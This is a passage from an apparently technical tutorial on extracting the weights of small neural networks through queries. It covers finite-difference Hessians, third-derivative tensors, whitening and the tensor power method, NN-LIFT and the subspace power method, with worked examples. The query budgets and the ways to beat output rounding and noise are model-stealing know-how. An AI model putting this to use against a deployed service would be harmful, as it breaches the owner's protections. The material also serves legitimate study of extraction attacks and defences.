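Many entries of the Hessian use some of the same outputs, so measuring the full matrix takes only (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 queries, or 2,145 for d = 64. A quadratic function of d inputs has that many coefficients, so no fixed stencil that is exact for every quadratic function can use fewer.

The one-sided formula saves queries but is less accurate, because the odd terms no longer cancel and the truncation error shrinks only in proportion to h. With exact outputs and h = 0.01, it gives −6.88 for the diagonal entry of the example, while the centred formula gives −7.02. With four-decimal outputs and a third derivative of at most 1, the best one-sided error bound for a diagonal entry is 0.11, compared with 0.008 for the centred formula. The one-sided formula may still be accurate enough for a service that returns 64-bit numbers.

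A centred alternative uses only two opposite corners for each mixed entry, together with the outputs already collected for the diagonal:

H_ij ≈ [f(x + h e_i + h e_j) + f(x − h e_i − h e_j) − f(x + h e_i) − f(x − h e_i) − f(x + h e_j) − f(x − h e_j) + 2f(x)] / (2h²).

This method takes d² + d + 1 queries, or 4,161 for d = 64, and its truncation error is still proportional to h². Errors in the outputs can affect the mixed second derivatives four times as much as they would with the four-corner formula.

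Sometimes the outsider needs only the second derivative along a single direction u, not the whole Hessian. Estimating it takes three queries, at x + hu, x and x − hu, however many inputs the network has. This keeps the number of queries low in the later search for signs and biases.

### Why each further order costs accuracy

For a k-th derivative, the centred formula with step h divides a combination of outputs by h^k, so an output error of tau contributes an error that scales as tau/h^k. The truncation error still scales as h². The total error is smallest when the step scales as tau^(1/(k + 2)), and this minimum error scales as tau^(2/(k + 2)). Mikulski and Uhl derive the same exponent for the step.

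Suppose that every derivative in the truncation error is at most 1. The usual centred formulas then have these error bounds at their best steps:

| Derivative in one input | tau = 10⁻¹⁶ | tau = 10⁻⁷ | tau = 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 |
| Second | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.008 |
| Third | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Fourth | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.007 | 0.05 |

Higher derivatives are even harder to measure for activation functions used in practice, because those derivatives grow with order. The truncation error of a third derivative depends on the fifth derivative, which is 16 for tanh at 0, and the seventh is −272. For the 199th derivatives in Buhmann and Pinkus's method, the exponent is 2/201. With 64-bit outputs, tau^(2/201) is 0.69, so even outputs accurate to sixteen digits would give almost no accuracy in the derivatives.

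The number of queries also grows with the order of the derivative. In their work on wide networks with biases, Fornasier and colleagues put the number needed for the full array of k-th derivatives on the order of d^k, where d is the input dimension. For d = 64, the Hessian has 2,080 distinct entries and the array of third derivatives has 45,760.

Errors in the derivatives carry over to the weights. The same paper assumes exact outputs and derivatives accurate to within some ε, and its bound on the error in the weight vectors grows with the square root of ε. The best ε for a Hessian is itself proportional to the square root of tau, so if the bound also holds when ε includes output error, it grows with the fourth root of tau. In this worst case, four more correct decimals in the outputs would guarantee only one more in the weights. When the ratios are well separated, simultaneous diagonalization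 produces weight errors roughly proportional to the derivative errors, so two more decimals in the outputs are enough to gain one in the weights.

### Averaging repeated queries

Some services return slightly different outputs for the same input, because of deliberate noise or variation in the computation. If the noise is independent from query to query and averages to zero, averaging N repeats of each query reduces the noise's typical size by a factor of sqrt(N). The error it causes in a second-derivative estimate falls by the same factor if the step size h stays fixed.

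Less noise also lets the outsider use a smaller h, but the smallest attainable error falls only as the square root of the noise. Averaging 10,000 repetitions of each query reduces the noise by a factor of 100 and the smallest error in a second derivative by a factor of 10. For d = 64, this increases the number of queries needed for a Hessian from 8,193 to about 82 million.

Averaging repeated queries at the same input does not reduce the error from deterministic rounding. The example network's output at (0.99, 0) is 0.452548, and a service that rounds to four decimals returns 0.4525 every time, so the average is also 0.4525. Averaging also doesn't help when the service computes its noise from the input, because equal inputs always receive equal noise.

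The outsider can reduce the rounding error by averaging Hessian estimates from many slightly shifted stencils. Near (1, 0), moving x_1 by 0.001 changes the output by about 22 rounding units, so a stencil shifted by that amount has largely unrelated rounding errors, and averaging cancels part of them. The result is an average of the Hessian over a small region rather than its value at one input.

Averaging repeated queries can recover detail lost to rounding if the service adds random noise before it rounds. If the noise is about as large as a rounding unit, the service returns 0.4525, 0.4526 or another nearby value for the output at (0.99, 0), in proportions that depend on the true output. The mean then converges very close to 0.452548. Engineers call this dithering and use it on purpose in digital audio.

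### Formulas with more points

Instead of repeating queries, the outsider can spend them on additional distances. Richardson extrapolation combines estimates made with two steps so that their leading truncation errors cancel. The error at 2h is about four times the error at h, so the combination is

(4 × estimate at h − estimate at 2h)/3.

With exact outputs, the estimate of the example's diagonal entry is −6.994 for h = 0.1 and −6.901 for h = 0.2. Combining the two estimates gives −7.025, about ten times closer to the true −7.022 than the better of the two. With outputs rounded to four decimals, the combined estimate is −7.03, which is still better than −7.00, but the improvement is smaller.

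Using more distances cancels more error terms. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains how to find the coefficients for such formulas by expanding each output in a Taylor series and solving linear equations that keep the wanted derivative and remove the others. For first derivatives, centred formulas can reach a truncation error of order h^(2p), where p grows with the number of points.

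A smaller truncation error allows a larger step, which also reduces the effect of output error on the derivative. Shi and colleagues give the best step size for any finite-difference formula. If the first uncancelled Taylor term has order q, the smallest error in a k-th derivative scales as tau^((q − k)/q), where tau is the bound on the output error. The ordinary centred formula for a second derivative has q = 4, so the exponent is 1/2. Combining two step sizes raises q to 6 and the exponent to 2/3. If the sixth derivative is at most 1, the error bound falls from 0.008 to 0.002 for four-decimal outputs, and from 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ for 64-bit outputs.

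Estimating a full Hessian with two step sizes takes 4d² + 1 queries, or 16,385 for d = 64, which is about twice as many as with one. If the higher derivatives are moderate, the extra points reduce the error far more than averaging two noisy answers would. But with each added step size, the error depends on a higher derivative, and for tanh these grow quickly. The exponent stays below 1 for every finite q, so no formula of this kind makes the error in a derivative shrink as fast as the error in the outputs.

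## Why use third-order tensors, and how are they decomposed?

Third derivatives are harder to measure than second derivatives. They are worth using because, unlike a single Hessian, a single tensor of third derivatives usually splits into rank-one terms in only one way, even if the weight vectors are not perpendicular.

Counting the unknowns suggests why third derivatives can determine the weights when the Hessian at one input cannot. A network with d inputs and d hidden neurons has d weight vectors with d entries each, so there are d² unknowns once each term's coefficient is absorbed into the length of its vector. The Hessian has only d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is too few. The third-derivative tensor has d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6, which is never less than d². For d = 64, there are 4,096 unknowns, 2,080 distinct Hessian entries and 45,760 distinct tensor entries.

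### Kruskal's condition

In 1977, Kruskal proved a condition that guarantees a unique decomposition, which having enough equations alone does not. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, states the condition using the K-rank of a set of vectors, which is the largest number k such that every k of the vectors are linearly independent. A third-order tensor with m rank-one terms involves three sets of m vectors, one for each index. Its decomposition is unique if the three K-ranks add up to at least 2m + 2.

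For third derivatives, all three sets are the weight vectors, so the condition is 3k ≥ 2m + 2, provided that every neuron has a non-zero coefficient. Some small cases:

| Weight vectors | m | k | 3k | 2m + 2 | Condition holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | yes |
| (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8), (0, 1) | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | no |
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 | yes |
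| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | no |
| the four unit vectors in four dimensions, and (1, 1, 1, 1) | 5 | 4 | 12 | 12 | yes |

The first row is the pair of weight vectors that cannot be recovered from a single Hessian. Adding (0, 1) makes the decomposition ambiguous, because three terms in two dimensions have six unknowns and the tensor has only four distinct entries. The last row has more neurons than inputs, but the decomposition is still unique. According to *Kruskal's theorem* (2009), the condition can hold for up to 3d/2 − 1 terms in a d-by-d-by-d tensor, which is 95 neurons for 64 inputs. Rhodes notes that the condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary.

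*A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) gives Kruskal's condition for a unique decomposition of a tensor of any order p. When the vectors are the same at every index, the condition is 2m ≤ p(k − 1) + 1. For a matrix, p is 2 and the condition becomes 2m ≤ 2k − 1, which can't hold because k is never larger than m.

As with two Hessians, even a unique decomposition leaves the length and sign of each weight vector open.

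### A slice is a difference of two Hessians

Fixing one index of a third-order tensor leaves a matrix, called a slice. More generally, the outsider can take a weighted sum of the slices, with the entries of a direction u as weights. By the chain rule, this sum is

a_1 g'''(w_1·x + b_1)(w_1·u) w_1w_1^T + ... + a_m g'''(w_m·x + b_m)(w_m·u) w_mw_m^T.

It is also the rate at which the Hessian H changes as x moves along u, so the outsider can estimate it from two nearby Hessians as

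[H(x + hu) − H(x − hu)]/(2h).

For the tanh network at (1, 0), with u along x_1 and h = 0.1, the first diagonal entry of the Hessian is −5.548 at (1.1, 0) and −8.144 at (0.9, 0). Dividing the difference by 2h = 0.2 gives an estimate of 12.98 for the third derivative. The true value is 13.87, and using h = 0.01 gives an estimate of 13.86.

The outsider therefore doesn't have to measure the full array. The average of the two Hessians approximates H(x), and their difference gives the slice. Simultaneously diagonalizing the average and the difference recovers the directions under the same conditions as before. With centred stencils and 64 inputs, this takes 16,386 queries. Estimating every third derivative with a fixed formula would take at least 45,760 queries, one for each distinct entry.

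But two Hessians from nearby inputs are almost equal, and dividing their small difference by 2h magnifies the errors. In the example, the ratios of the slice's coefficients to the Hessian's are −1.94 and −1.61. The ratios from the Hessians at (1, 0) and (0, 0) were −1 and 0.45, which are much easier to tell apart. Someone who can choose widely separated inputs has little need for third derivatives. Third derivatives matter more when the data provide only one matrix, as in passive sampling.

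### Whitening and the tensor power method

The standard algorithm first makes the unknown vectors perpendicular and then finds them one at a time. *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues, 2012) analyses it for statistical models with hidden variables, such as the topics of documents. These models' tensors have the same form as those of a network.

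Suppose the weight vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are 37 degrees apart. Their coefficients are both 1 in a second-order matrix M, and 2 and 1 in a third-order tensor T. Then M is

[5 4]
[4 5],

with eigenvalue 9 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1). Whitening divides the part of each vector along an eigenvector by the square root of the eigenvalue, so it shrinks vectors by a factor of 3 along (1, 1) and leaves them unchanged along (1, −1). The whitening matrix W has the columns (0.236, 0.236) and (0.707, −0.707), and W^T M W is the identity.

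Multiplying the weight vectors by W^T gives v_1 = (0.707, 0.707) and v_2 = (0.707, −0.707), which are perpendicular. This is always true because v_1v_1^T + v_2v_2^T equals W^T M W, which is the identity, and two such matrices can add up to the two-by-two identity only if v_1 and v_2 are perpendicular and have length one. The outsider can't see these vectors but can apply W^T to each index of T, which gives the whitened tensor 2 v_1^⊗3 + v_2^⊗3.

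Whitening also makes the tensor smaller when there are fewer neurons than inputs, because each side of the whitened tensor has length m, the number of neurons. With 64 inputs and 20 neurons, the whitened tensor has 1,540 distinct entries.

The next step is the tensor power iteration. Start with any vector u of length one, and compute a new vector whose i-th entry is the sum of T_ijl u_j u_l over all j and l, where T is now the whitened tensor. Rescale the new vector to length one and repeat. In the example, the new vector before rescaling is

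2(v_1·u)² v_1 + (v_2·u)² v_2.

Squaring the dot products makes the larger one dominate. If r is the component of u along v_1 divided by its component along v_2, each step changes r to 2r². Starting from (1, 0) gives:

| Step | u | r | Angle from v_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 45° |
| 1 | (0.949, 0.316) | 2 | 27° |
| 2 | (0.789, 0.614) | 8 | 7° |
| 3 | (0.713, 0.702) | 128 | 0.4° |
| 4 | (0.707, 0.707) | 32,768 | 0.002° |

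The number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. A starting vector with r between 0 and 1/2 leads to v_2 instead. If r is exactly 1/2, the iteration doesn't move, but a random start has probability zero of landing there. The iteration would also work with equal coefficients, whereas a matrix with equal eigenvalues doesn't have unique eigenvectors.

Once the outsider has v_1, multiplying the tensor by v_1 along all three indices gives the coefficient of v_1^⊗3, which is 2. Subtracting 2 v_1^⊗3 from the tensor leaves v_2^⊗3, and a second run finds v_2. Solving W^T w = v for each vector undoes the whitening and gives (2, 1) and (1, 2).

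The lengths are correct only because both coefficients in M equal 1. If the coefficient is c_j, the last step returns w_j multiplied by the square root of c_j. In the topic models, the same coefficients appear in M and T, which determines the lengths. In a network, the coefficients in M and T contain different derivatives of g, so the algorithm finds only the directions of the weight vectors.

With an inexact tensor, Anandkumar and colleagues start each search from many random vectors and keep the result with the largest coefficient. Let ε be the largest value that the error in the whitened tensor gives when multiplied by the same unit vector along all three indices. If ε is below a constant times the smallest coefficient divided by m, with high probability the error in each v_j is at most 8ε divided by the coefficient of v_j. If ε = 0.01 is small enough for the theorem to apply, the bounds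 in the example are 0.04 and 0.08, or about 2 and 5 degrees. The hard part of the proof was showing that errors from earlier subtractions don't accumulate.

Whitening can magnify the errors by up to the cube of the largest factor by which W stretches a vector. For two unit vectors with coefficients of 1 in M, this cube is about 4 when the angle between them is 53 degrees and about 534 when it is 10 degrees.

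Whitening also requires the coefficients in M to be positive, because otherwise no real matrix W turns M into the identity. Simultaneous diagonalization doesn't require this. In the tanh network, both coefficients are positive at (0, 0), but one is negative at (1, 0), so the outsider can't use the Hessian at (1, 0) for whitening. In other networks, the outsider may have to combine Hessians from several inputs to get a suitable M.

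As *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (2017) points out, undoing the whitening also requires linearly independent vectors. So the algorithm can't recover the five vectors in four dimensions, even though their tensor has a unique decomposition.

### Averages in place of finite differences

*Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* (Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar, 2015) applies this algorithm to networks without finite differences. Its method, NN-LIFT, needs only passive samples, meaning inputs drawn at random from a known probability density p(x), together with their outputs.

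The idea is easiest to see with one input. If f(x)p(x) goes to zero at both ends of the range, integration by parts gives

∫ f'(x) p(x) dx = −∫ f(x) p'(x) dx.

The left side is the average slope of f over the random inputs. The right side is the average of f(x) multiplied by −p'(x)/p(x), which contains no derivative of f. This equation is a form of Stein's identity, and −p'(x)/p(x) is the first-order score function of the density. Integrating by parts three times gives the version that NN-LIFT uses:

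average of f(x) S_3(x) = average of ∇³f(x), where S_3(x) = −∇³p(x)/p(x).

With d inputs, S_3(x) is a third-order tensor. For one input with a standard normal density, it is x³ − 3x. We can check this with f(x) = x³, whose third derivative is 6 everywhere. The average of f(x)S_3(x) = x³(x³ − 3x) is the average of x⁶ minus three times the average of x⁴, which is 15 − 9 = 6, equal to the third derivative.

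A finite sample gives this average only approximately. The product x³(x³ − 3x) has a standard deviation of 75, so about 1.6 million samples are needed to reduce the typical error to 1 percent. A centred finite difference with exact outputs gives the answer, 6, from four queries.

The average third derivative of a network is a tensor with one rank-one term per neuron. The coefficient of w_j^⊗3 is a_j times the average of g'''(w_j·x + b_j). Replacing S_3 with the second-order score function S_2(x) = ∇²p(x)/p(x) gives the average Hessian, which has g'' in place of g'''. The average Hessian is a single matrix, which can be split into rank-one terms in many ways, so NN-LIFT uses it only for whitening and takes the directions from the third-order tensor.

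### The steps and guarantee of NN-LIFT

NN-LIFT first averages y_i S_3(x_i) over the n samples, where y_i is the output for input x_i, and decomposes the resulting tensor with the power method. It then finds the biases with a Fourier transform, which writes a function as a sum of waves. Each neuron varies only along its own weight vector, so its waves all run in that direction. To isolate one neuron, NN-LIFT picks random wave frequencies ω in a narrow cone around the recovered direction and averages

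(y_i/p(x_i)) e^(−i ω_i·x_i),

where the i in front of ω_i is the imaginary unit. Shifting a wave changes its phase, so the phase of this complex average gives the bias. Its magnitude gives the size of the output weight, but NN-LIFT normally finds the output weights and an overall output bias by ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients.

The main theorem assumes that samples come from a network of this form, possibly with noise in the outputs, and that:

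- the weight vectors are linearly independent, have length one, and have biases between −1 and 1;
- the average of g''' and the average of g'' are non-zero for every neuron;
- g has bounded slope and satisfies g(z) = 1 − g(−z), as the logistic sigmoid does;
- the density is known and smooth, f and p satisfy conditions at the boundary that justify the integration by parts, and p(x) is at least some ψ > 0 on a bounded set of inputs;
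- the output noise rarely takes extreme values, and no sample has too much influence on the regression.

The condition g(−z) = 1 − g(z) lets the method work even if the decomposition returns −w_j instead of w_j. The Fourier step then returns −b_j, so the neuron's value changes from g(z) to 1 − g(z). The regression compensates by flipping the sign of the output weight and adjusting the output bias. Tanh meets this condition only after it is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

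Whitening in real arithmetic requires more than non-zero averages of g''. The formula takes the square roots of the coefficients in the average Hessian, so these coefficients must be positive. This condition can easily fail when the neurons' output weights have both signs.

Under the stated assumptions, the mean squared difference between the copy and the network is of order ε², up to logarithmic factors, if the number of samples is at least of order

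(m/ε²) × average of ‖M_3(x) M_3(x)^T‖ × (a polynomial in other quantities).

Here M_3(x) is S_3(x) rearranged as a d-by-d² matrix, and the double bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. For standard normal inputs, the average grows as d³. With 64 inputs, 20 neurons and ε = 0.1, m d³/ε² is about 520 million, not counting constants and the polynomial factor. One of the other quantities is the smallest singular value of the weight matrix, which is small when the weight vectors are nearly dependent. The number of samples grows with the inverse sixth power of this value, so halving the value multiplies the number of samples by 64.

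For normally distributed inputs, sampling error scales as d^1.5/√n in the third-order tensor and as d/√n in the whitening matrix M. Janzamin and colleagues' bound on the weight error grows in proportion to the tensor error, but only with the cube of the error in M.

The derivation cubes the error in the whitening matrix W, which understates the resulting error because it omits terms that mix the true matrix with its error. In one dimension, if the true W is 1 and the estimate is 0.9, whitening multiplies the tensor by 0.9³ = 0.729 instead of 1. The error is 0.271, but the derivation counts only 0.1³ = 0.001. The growth with d³ may well remain after this is corrected, since for normal inputs the error in M is smaller than the tensor error by a factor of about √d.

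The number of samples needed for the Fourier step grows with 1/ψ, because dividing by p(x) gives inputs from rare regions a large weight. This can be a serious problem in high dimensions. If the inputs fill a ball of radius 8 in 64 dimensions, ψ can be at most about 5 × 10⁻³⁹, since the density must integrate to 1. The bound on the weight directions doesn't contain ψ, so this problem affects only the later parameters. Janzamin and colleagues also suggest finding each bias by a grid search once the directions are known.

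The regression adds error from the finite sample and from output noise. Imprecise directions and biases cause a third error, which more samples in the regression alone won't remove.

A second theorem covers target functions that no network of the chosen size computes exactly. It requires the target to be very smooth and adds an approximation error, part of which shrinks as m grows. The theorem could help an outsider who has misjudged m, but the recovered vectors would describe an approximating network rather than the target.

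### What passive samples gain and cost

Errors in the outputs affect averages much less than finite differences, because averaging doesn't divide the errors by a small h³. With one normal input, rounding the outputs to four decimals changes the average third derivative by at most 0.00012, while the best centred finite difference had an error bound of 0.03. Random noise with mean zero averages out as the sample grows.

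NN-LIFT can also use labels of 0 and 1 if each label is random and equals 1 with probability f(x), because the average label at x is then f(x). A service that always returns the more likely label doesn't meet this condition, and the third derivatives of its average output don't split into one term per neuron.

This approach mainly requires knowing the density of the inputs. Janzamin and colleagues point to several ways of estimating score functions from data, but *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks* (2018) calls the task "extremely challenging" because it involves higher derivatives of an unknown density. Standard density estimators don't converge to the right score functions, and existing heuristics aren't guaranteed to. An outsider who can submit inputs can avoid the problem by drawing them from a normal distribution, whose density is known, but this takes far more queries than estimating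 a few Hessians.

Averaging can also make a neuron disappear from the average Hessian. This happens to a tanh neuron with zero bias when the density is the same at x and −x, because g'' is an odd function and its positive and negative values cancel. In that case, Janzamin and colleagues whiten with a randomly weighted sum of the tensor's slices instead of the average Hessian.

GELU, SiLU and ReLU are each an even function plus a straight line, so their third derivatives are odd and average to zero under a normal distribution centred at zero. A neuron with one of these activations then contributes nothing to the third-order tensor, however many samples are used. An outsider who draws the inputs can prevent this by centring the distribution away from zero.

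## What if there are more neurons than inputs, and how are signs and biases found?

Simultaneous diagonalization fails for an overcomplete network, one with more neurons than inputs, because its weight vectors are linearly dependent. The matrices w_jw_j^T can still be linearly independent, because a symmetric d-by-d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. *Efficient identification of wide shallow neural networks with biases* (Fornasier, Klock and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2022 paper, uses this to recover networks with many more neurons than inputs.

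For example, a network might have three inputs and four neurons with weight vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1)/√3. The first three neurons affect only the diagonal of the Hessian, and the fourth adds the same number to every entry, so H_12 = H_13 = H_23 in every Hessian of this network. Hessians at four different input points are normally enough to reveal this pattern.

The outsider then looks for vectors u of length one for which uu^T has the same pattern, so that

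u_1u_2 = u_1u_3 = u_2u_3.

If no entry of u is zero, all three entries must be equal, which gives (1, 1, 1)/√3. If one entry is zero, all three products are zero, so only one entry of u can be non-zero. The only solutions are the four weight vectors and their negatives.

When the network has more neurons than inputs, the outsider measures Hessians at many random inputs and writes each as a list of d² numbers. With exact measurements, the lists span a space of dimension m. Measurement errors move the lists slightly out of this space, so the outsider uses a singular value decomposition to find the m directions in which the lists are largest, and ignores the other directions.

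### The subspace power method

The search for rank-one matrices in this space uses the projection P, which replaces a matrix with the closest matrix in the space. Let F(u) be the sum of the squared entries of P(uu^T). When u has length one, the squared entries of uu^T add up to 1, so F(u) is at most 1 and equals 1 only if uu^T is in the space. In the example, P keeps the diagonal and replaces the three off-diagonal entries with their average.

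The subspace power method climbs towards a maximum of F. It starts from a random vector u of length one, computes

u + 2γ P(uu^T)u,

rescales the result to length one, and repeats. The vector P(uu^T)u is a quarter of the gradient of F, and γ sets the size of the step. Starting the example at (1, 2, 2)/3 with γ = 2 gives:

| Step | u | F(u) | Angle from (1, 1, 1)/√3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.333, 0.667, 0.667) | 0.934 | 15.8° |
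| 1 | (0.433, 0.637, 0.637) | 0.977 | 9.6° |
| 2 | (0.485, 0.618, 0.618) | 0.991 | 6.2° |
| 3 | (0.516, 0.606, 0.606) | 0.996 | 4.2° |

Each later step reduces the angle by roughly a quarter. A start close to (1, 0, 0) leads to that weight vector instead. Unlike the tensor power method, this search doesn't need whitening, so the weight vectors don't have to be independent. It also takes less computation than the earlier search over whole matrices, since u has only d entries.

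One run finds one neuron, and later runs often find the same neuron again. If every run is equally likely to end at any of the m neurons, the average number of runs needed to find them all grows as m log m. The average is about 8 runs for four neurons and 7,500 for 1,000 neurons. The runs use only the stored Hessians, so they need no new queries.

A run can also end at a local maximum that isn't a weight vector. With accurate Hessians, F is close to 1 at a weight vector, so the outsider discards any result where F is below some threshold. Fornasier and colleagues use a threshold of 1/2 in their proof.

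### The limit near d²/2

The matrix uu^T lies in the measured space only if u satisfies d(d + 1)/2 − m equations, one for each dimension that the space lacks. A unit vector has d − 1 free parameters. If there are fewer equations than that, each weight vector belongs to a continuous family of solutions, and the outsider can't tell which is the true one.

The example has two equations and two free numbers, so it is already at the limit. Adding a fifth neuron with weight vector (1, −1, 0)/√2 makes H_12 independent of the other two off-diagonal entries. The only remaining condition is u_1u_3 = u_2u_3, and every vector with u_3 = 0 satisfies it.

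Fornasier and colleagues put the limit at about d(d − 1)/2 neurons, or 1,225 for 50 inputs. As m approaches this limit, F becomes flatter and its maxima become harder to find. The limit applies to any method that uses only Hessians, however many it measures.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem covers networks whose output weights are all 1 and whose weight vectors are random, drawn uniformly from the vectors of length one. In many dimensions, such vectors are very likely to be incoherent, meaning that no two of them point in nearly the same or opposite directions. The theorem also assumes that:

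- the outsider knows m and g and receives exact outputs;
- the biases lie in a fixed interval around zero, which depends on g;
- the Hessians vary enough from input to input to reveal all m rank-one terms, as measured by a number α > 0;
- d is large, and m log² m is at most a constant times d².

Under these conditions, the method recovers all weight vectors and biases with high probability using on the order of d m² log² m queries. It needs on the order of m + m² log(m)/d Hessians, and each Hessian takes roughly d² queries. The second factor of log m makes failure unlikely.

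The error in each weight vector is at most a constant times (m/α)^(1/4) √ε, where ε is the error in the derivatives. An error of ε in the derivatives tilts the measured space by at most a constant times √(m/α) ε. The maxima of F lie within the square root of that tilt from the true vectors, which is why the bound contains √ε.

The theorem doesn't give its constants, and its conditions are strict unless those constants are favourable. If the constants are 1 and d is 50, the condition on m allows at most 112 neurons. For 1,000 neurons, the derivatives would have to be accurate to about 10⁻¹⁴, but with 64-bit outputs the ordinary centred formula gives second derivatives accurate only to about 10⁻⁸.

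The theorem also doesn't bound the running time when m exceeds d. Every run of the power method converges, but the proof doesn't bound how many runs end at false maxima. The estimate of m log m runs assumes that none do. Fornasier and colleagues say the difficulty of the overcomplete case is telling the true maxima from the false ones.

### Signs and biases from derivatives at zero

Like the earlier decompositions, the power method doesn't recover the biases or the signs of the weight vectors. Fornasier and colleagues reject treating each bias as an extra weight on an input that always equals 1, because the extended weight vectors would no longer be incoherent. The outsider also couldn't vary the extra input to measure derivatives.

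They instead measure second and third derivatives at x = 0 along each recovered direction. Let v_i be the recovered directions, each equal to w_i or −w_i. The second derivative along v_i is

g''(b_1)(w_1·v_i)² + ... + g''(b_m)(w_m·v_i)².

The squares don't depend on the unknown signs, so the outsider can calculate them from v_j instead of w_j. This gives m linear equations for the m unknown values g''(b_j). The third derivatives give similar equations with cubes, whose solutions are g'''(b_j) if v_j has the correct sign and −g'''(b_j) if it doesn't.

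Consider a tanh network with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and biases 0.3 and −0.2. Suppose the power method returned v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (−0.6, −0.8), so the second sign is wrong. The second derivatives along v_1 and v_2 are −0.397 and 0.187. Since v_1·v_2 is −0.6, whose square is 0.36, the equations are

C_1 + 0.36 C_2 = −0.397
0.36 C_1 + C_2 = 0.187.

Their solution is C_1 = −0.533 and C_2 = 0.379. The third derivatives are −1.731 and 1.992, and the cube of −0.6 is −0.216. Solving the third-derivative equations gives −1.364 and 1.697. The third derivative of tanh is negative near zero, so the positive value means that v_2 has the wrong sign, and the outsider flips it to (0.6, 0.8).

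To find the biases, the outsider looks up where tanh'' equals −0.533 and 0.379, which gives 0.3 and −0.2 if the biases are known to be small. Without that restriction, the first bias could also be 1.16, where tanh'' is −0.533 too. The theorem therefore requires g'' to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing over the interval of allowed biases. For tanh, Fornasier and colleagues give an interval from about −0.6 to 0.6. A more careful method could also use the size of the third derivative to tell the two values apart, since it is 1.36 at 0.3 and only 0.67 at 1.16.

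This step needs few queries. With one step size, the centred formulas for both derivatives use four inputs on each line plus x = 0, which all the lines share, so 1,000 neurons take 4,001 queries. But the weight vectors must be accurate, because their errors also affect the squares and cubes in the equations.

The outsider then keeps the weight vectors fixed and refines the biases by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the squared difference between the copy's outputs and the target's at random inputs. If the weight vectors are exact and the starting biases are close enough, the biases converge to the true values, and the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. If the weight vectors have small errors, the biases settle near the true values, at a distance that depends on those errors.

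### Experiments with tanh networks

Fornasier and colleagues tested the whole procedure on random tanh networks with biases between −0.5 and 0.5. The largest had 50 inputs and 1,000 neurons. They estimated the Hessians using centred differences with a step of 0.01, then ran the power method from about 35,000 random starts in parallel.

They recovered all the weights, signs and biases consistently over ten repetitions. Finding the weights took at most 112 seconds on one graphics processor, including measuring the Hessians, and every complete run took less than five minutes. The total time depends partly on a time limit, because they stopped refining the biases after 180 seconds if the error wasn't already very small.

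For comparison, they trained a second network of the same size on the target's outputs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a network. SGD worked when there were few neurons. For 50 inputs and 1,000 neurons, they tried several learning rates with 50 minutes of training and found no setting that worked, although they had made the task easier by drawing the true biases closer to zero, where SGD started.

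The number of queries is large compared with the network's roughly 50,000 free parameters (49 for each unit-length weight vector, plus 1,000 biases). The experiment used 3,913 Hessians (m log d). Each takes 5,001 queries with the four-corner formula, so together they take about 19.6 million, or about 390 per parameter. Refining the biases took another 2.5 million. The centred formula with two corners would reduce the 19.6 million to about 10 million.

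The comparison with SGD shows that the derivative method can succeed well beyond the range where the theorem clearly applies, at least for random weights and exact outputs. It doesn't show which method is better with the same number of queries, because SGD used fewer outputs (6.25 million in the basic comparison), and they came from random inputs rather than carefully spaced ones.

With 0.4d² neurons, where d is the number of inputs, recovery of the weights was less accurate for small d. Fornasier and colleagues suggest that this is because random vectors are less reliably incoherent in few dimensions and because these networks are closer to the limit on the number of neurons. A network with 10 inputs has 40 neurons and a limit of 45, while one with 50 inputs has 1,000 neurons and a limit of 1,225.

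### Unknown lengths and output weights

Most networks have output weights other than 1 and weight vectors of different lengths. The power method still applies, because these numbers only change the coefficients of the rank-one terms. But the outsider now has to find the length of each neuron's weight vector, along with the neuron's bias and output weight, and the second and third derivatives at a single input are not enough to determine all three.

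The stored Hessians contain the missing information. Once the directions v_j are known, the outsider can find the coefficient of each v_jv_j^T in every Hessian by solving linear equations. If neuron j has weight vector L_jv_j, its coefficient at input x is

a_j L_j² g''(L_j(v_j·x) + b_j).

The coefficients from all the Hessians, plotted against v_j·x, lie on a stretched and shifted copy of the curve g''. For GELU, g'' peaks at 0 with a value of 0.798 and crosses zero at ±√2.

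Suppose the outsider finds a peak of height 9.57 at v_j·x = 0.5, with zeros at −0.207 and 1.207. The zeros are 0.707 from the peak, half the distance of 1.414 for a weight vector of length 1, so the length L_j is 2. The peak occurs where 2(0.5) + b_j = 0, so the bias b_j is −1. The peak height is 9.57 = a_j · 4 · 0.798, so the output weight a_j is 3. With noisy Hessians, the outsider would fit the curve to all the points. The 3,913 Hessians in the experiment would give 3,913 points per neuron without new queries.

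Other authors fit the remaining parameters directly to the outputs. Fiedler and colleagues fit the scaling factors and biases of deeper networks by least squares, a step they describe as heuristic. Hasan and Vassilev keep the recovered directions fixed and fit all the other parameters of a transformer block to additional queries. Output weights are the easiest to fit because the output is linear in them once the other parameters are known.

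Unequal output weights also make some neurons harder to find. If one neuron's output weight is a hundredth the size of the others, its coefficients are too, and α can fall by a factor of up to 10,000. If the theorem's error bound held for such networks, it would grow tenfold. With enough measurement error, the singular value decomposition could drop the neuron.

### Why second derivatives hide the signs for GELU and SiLU

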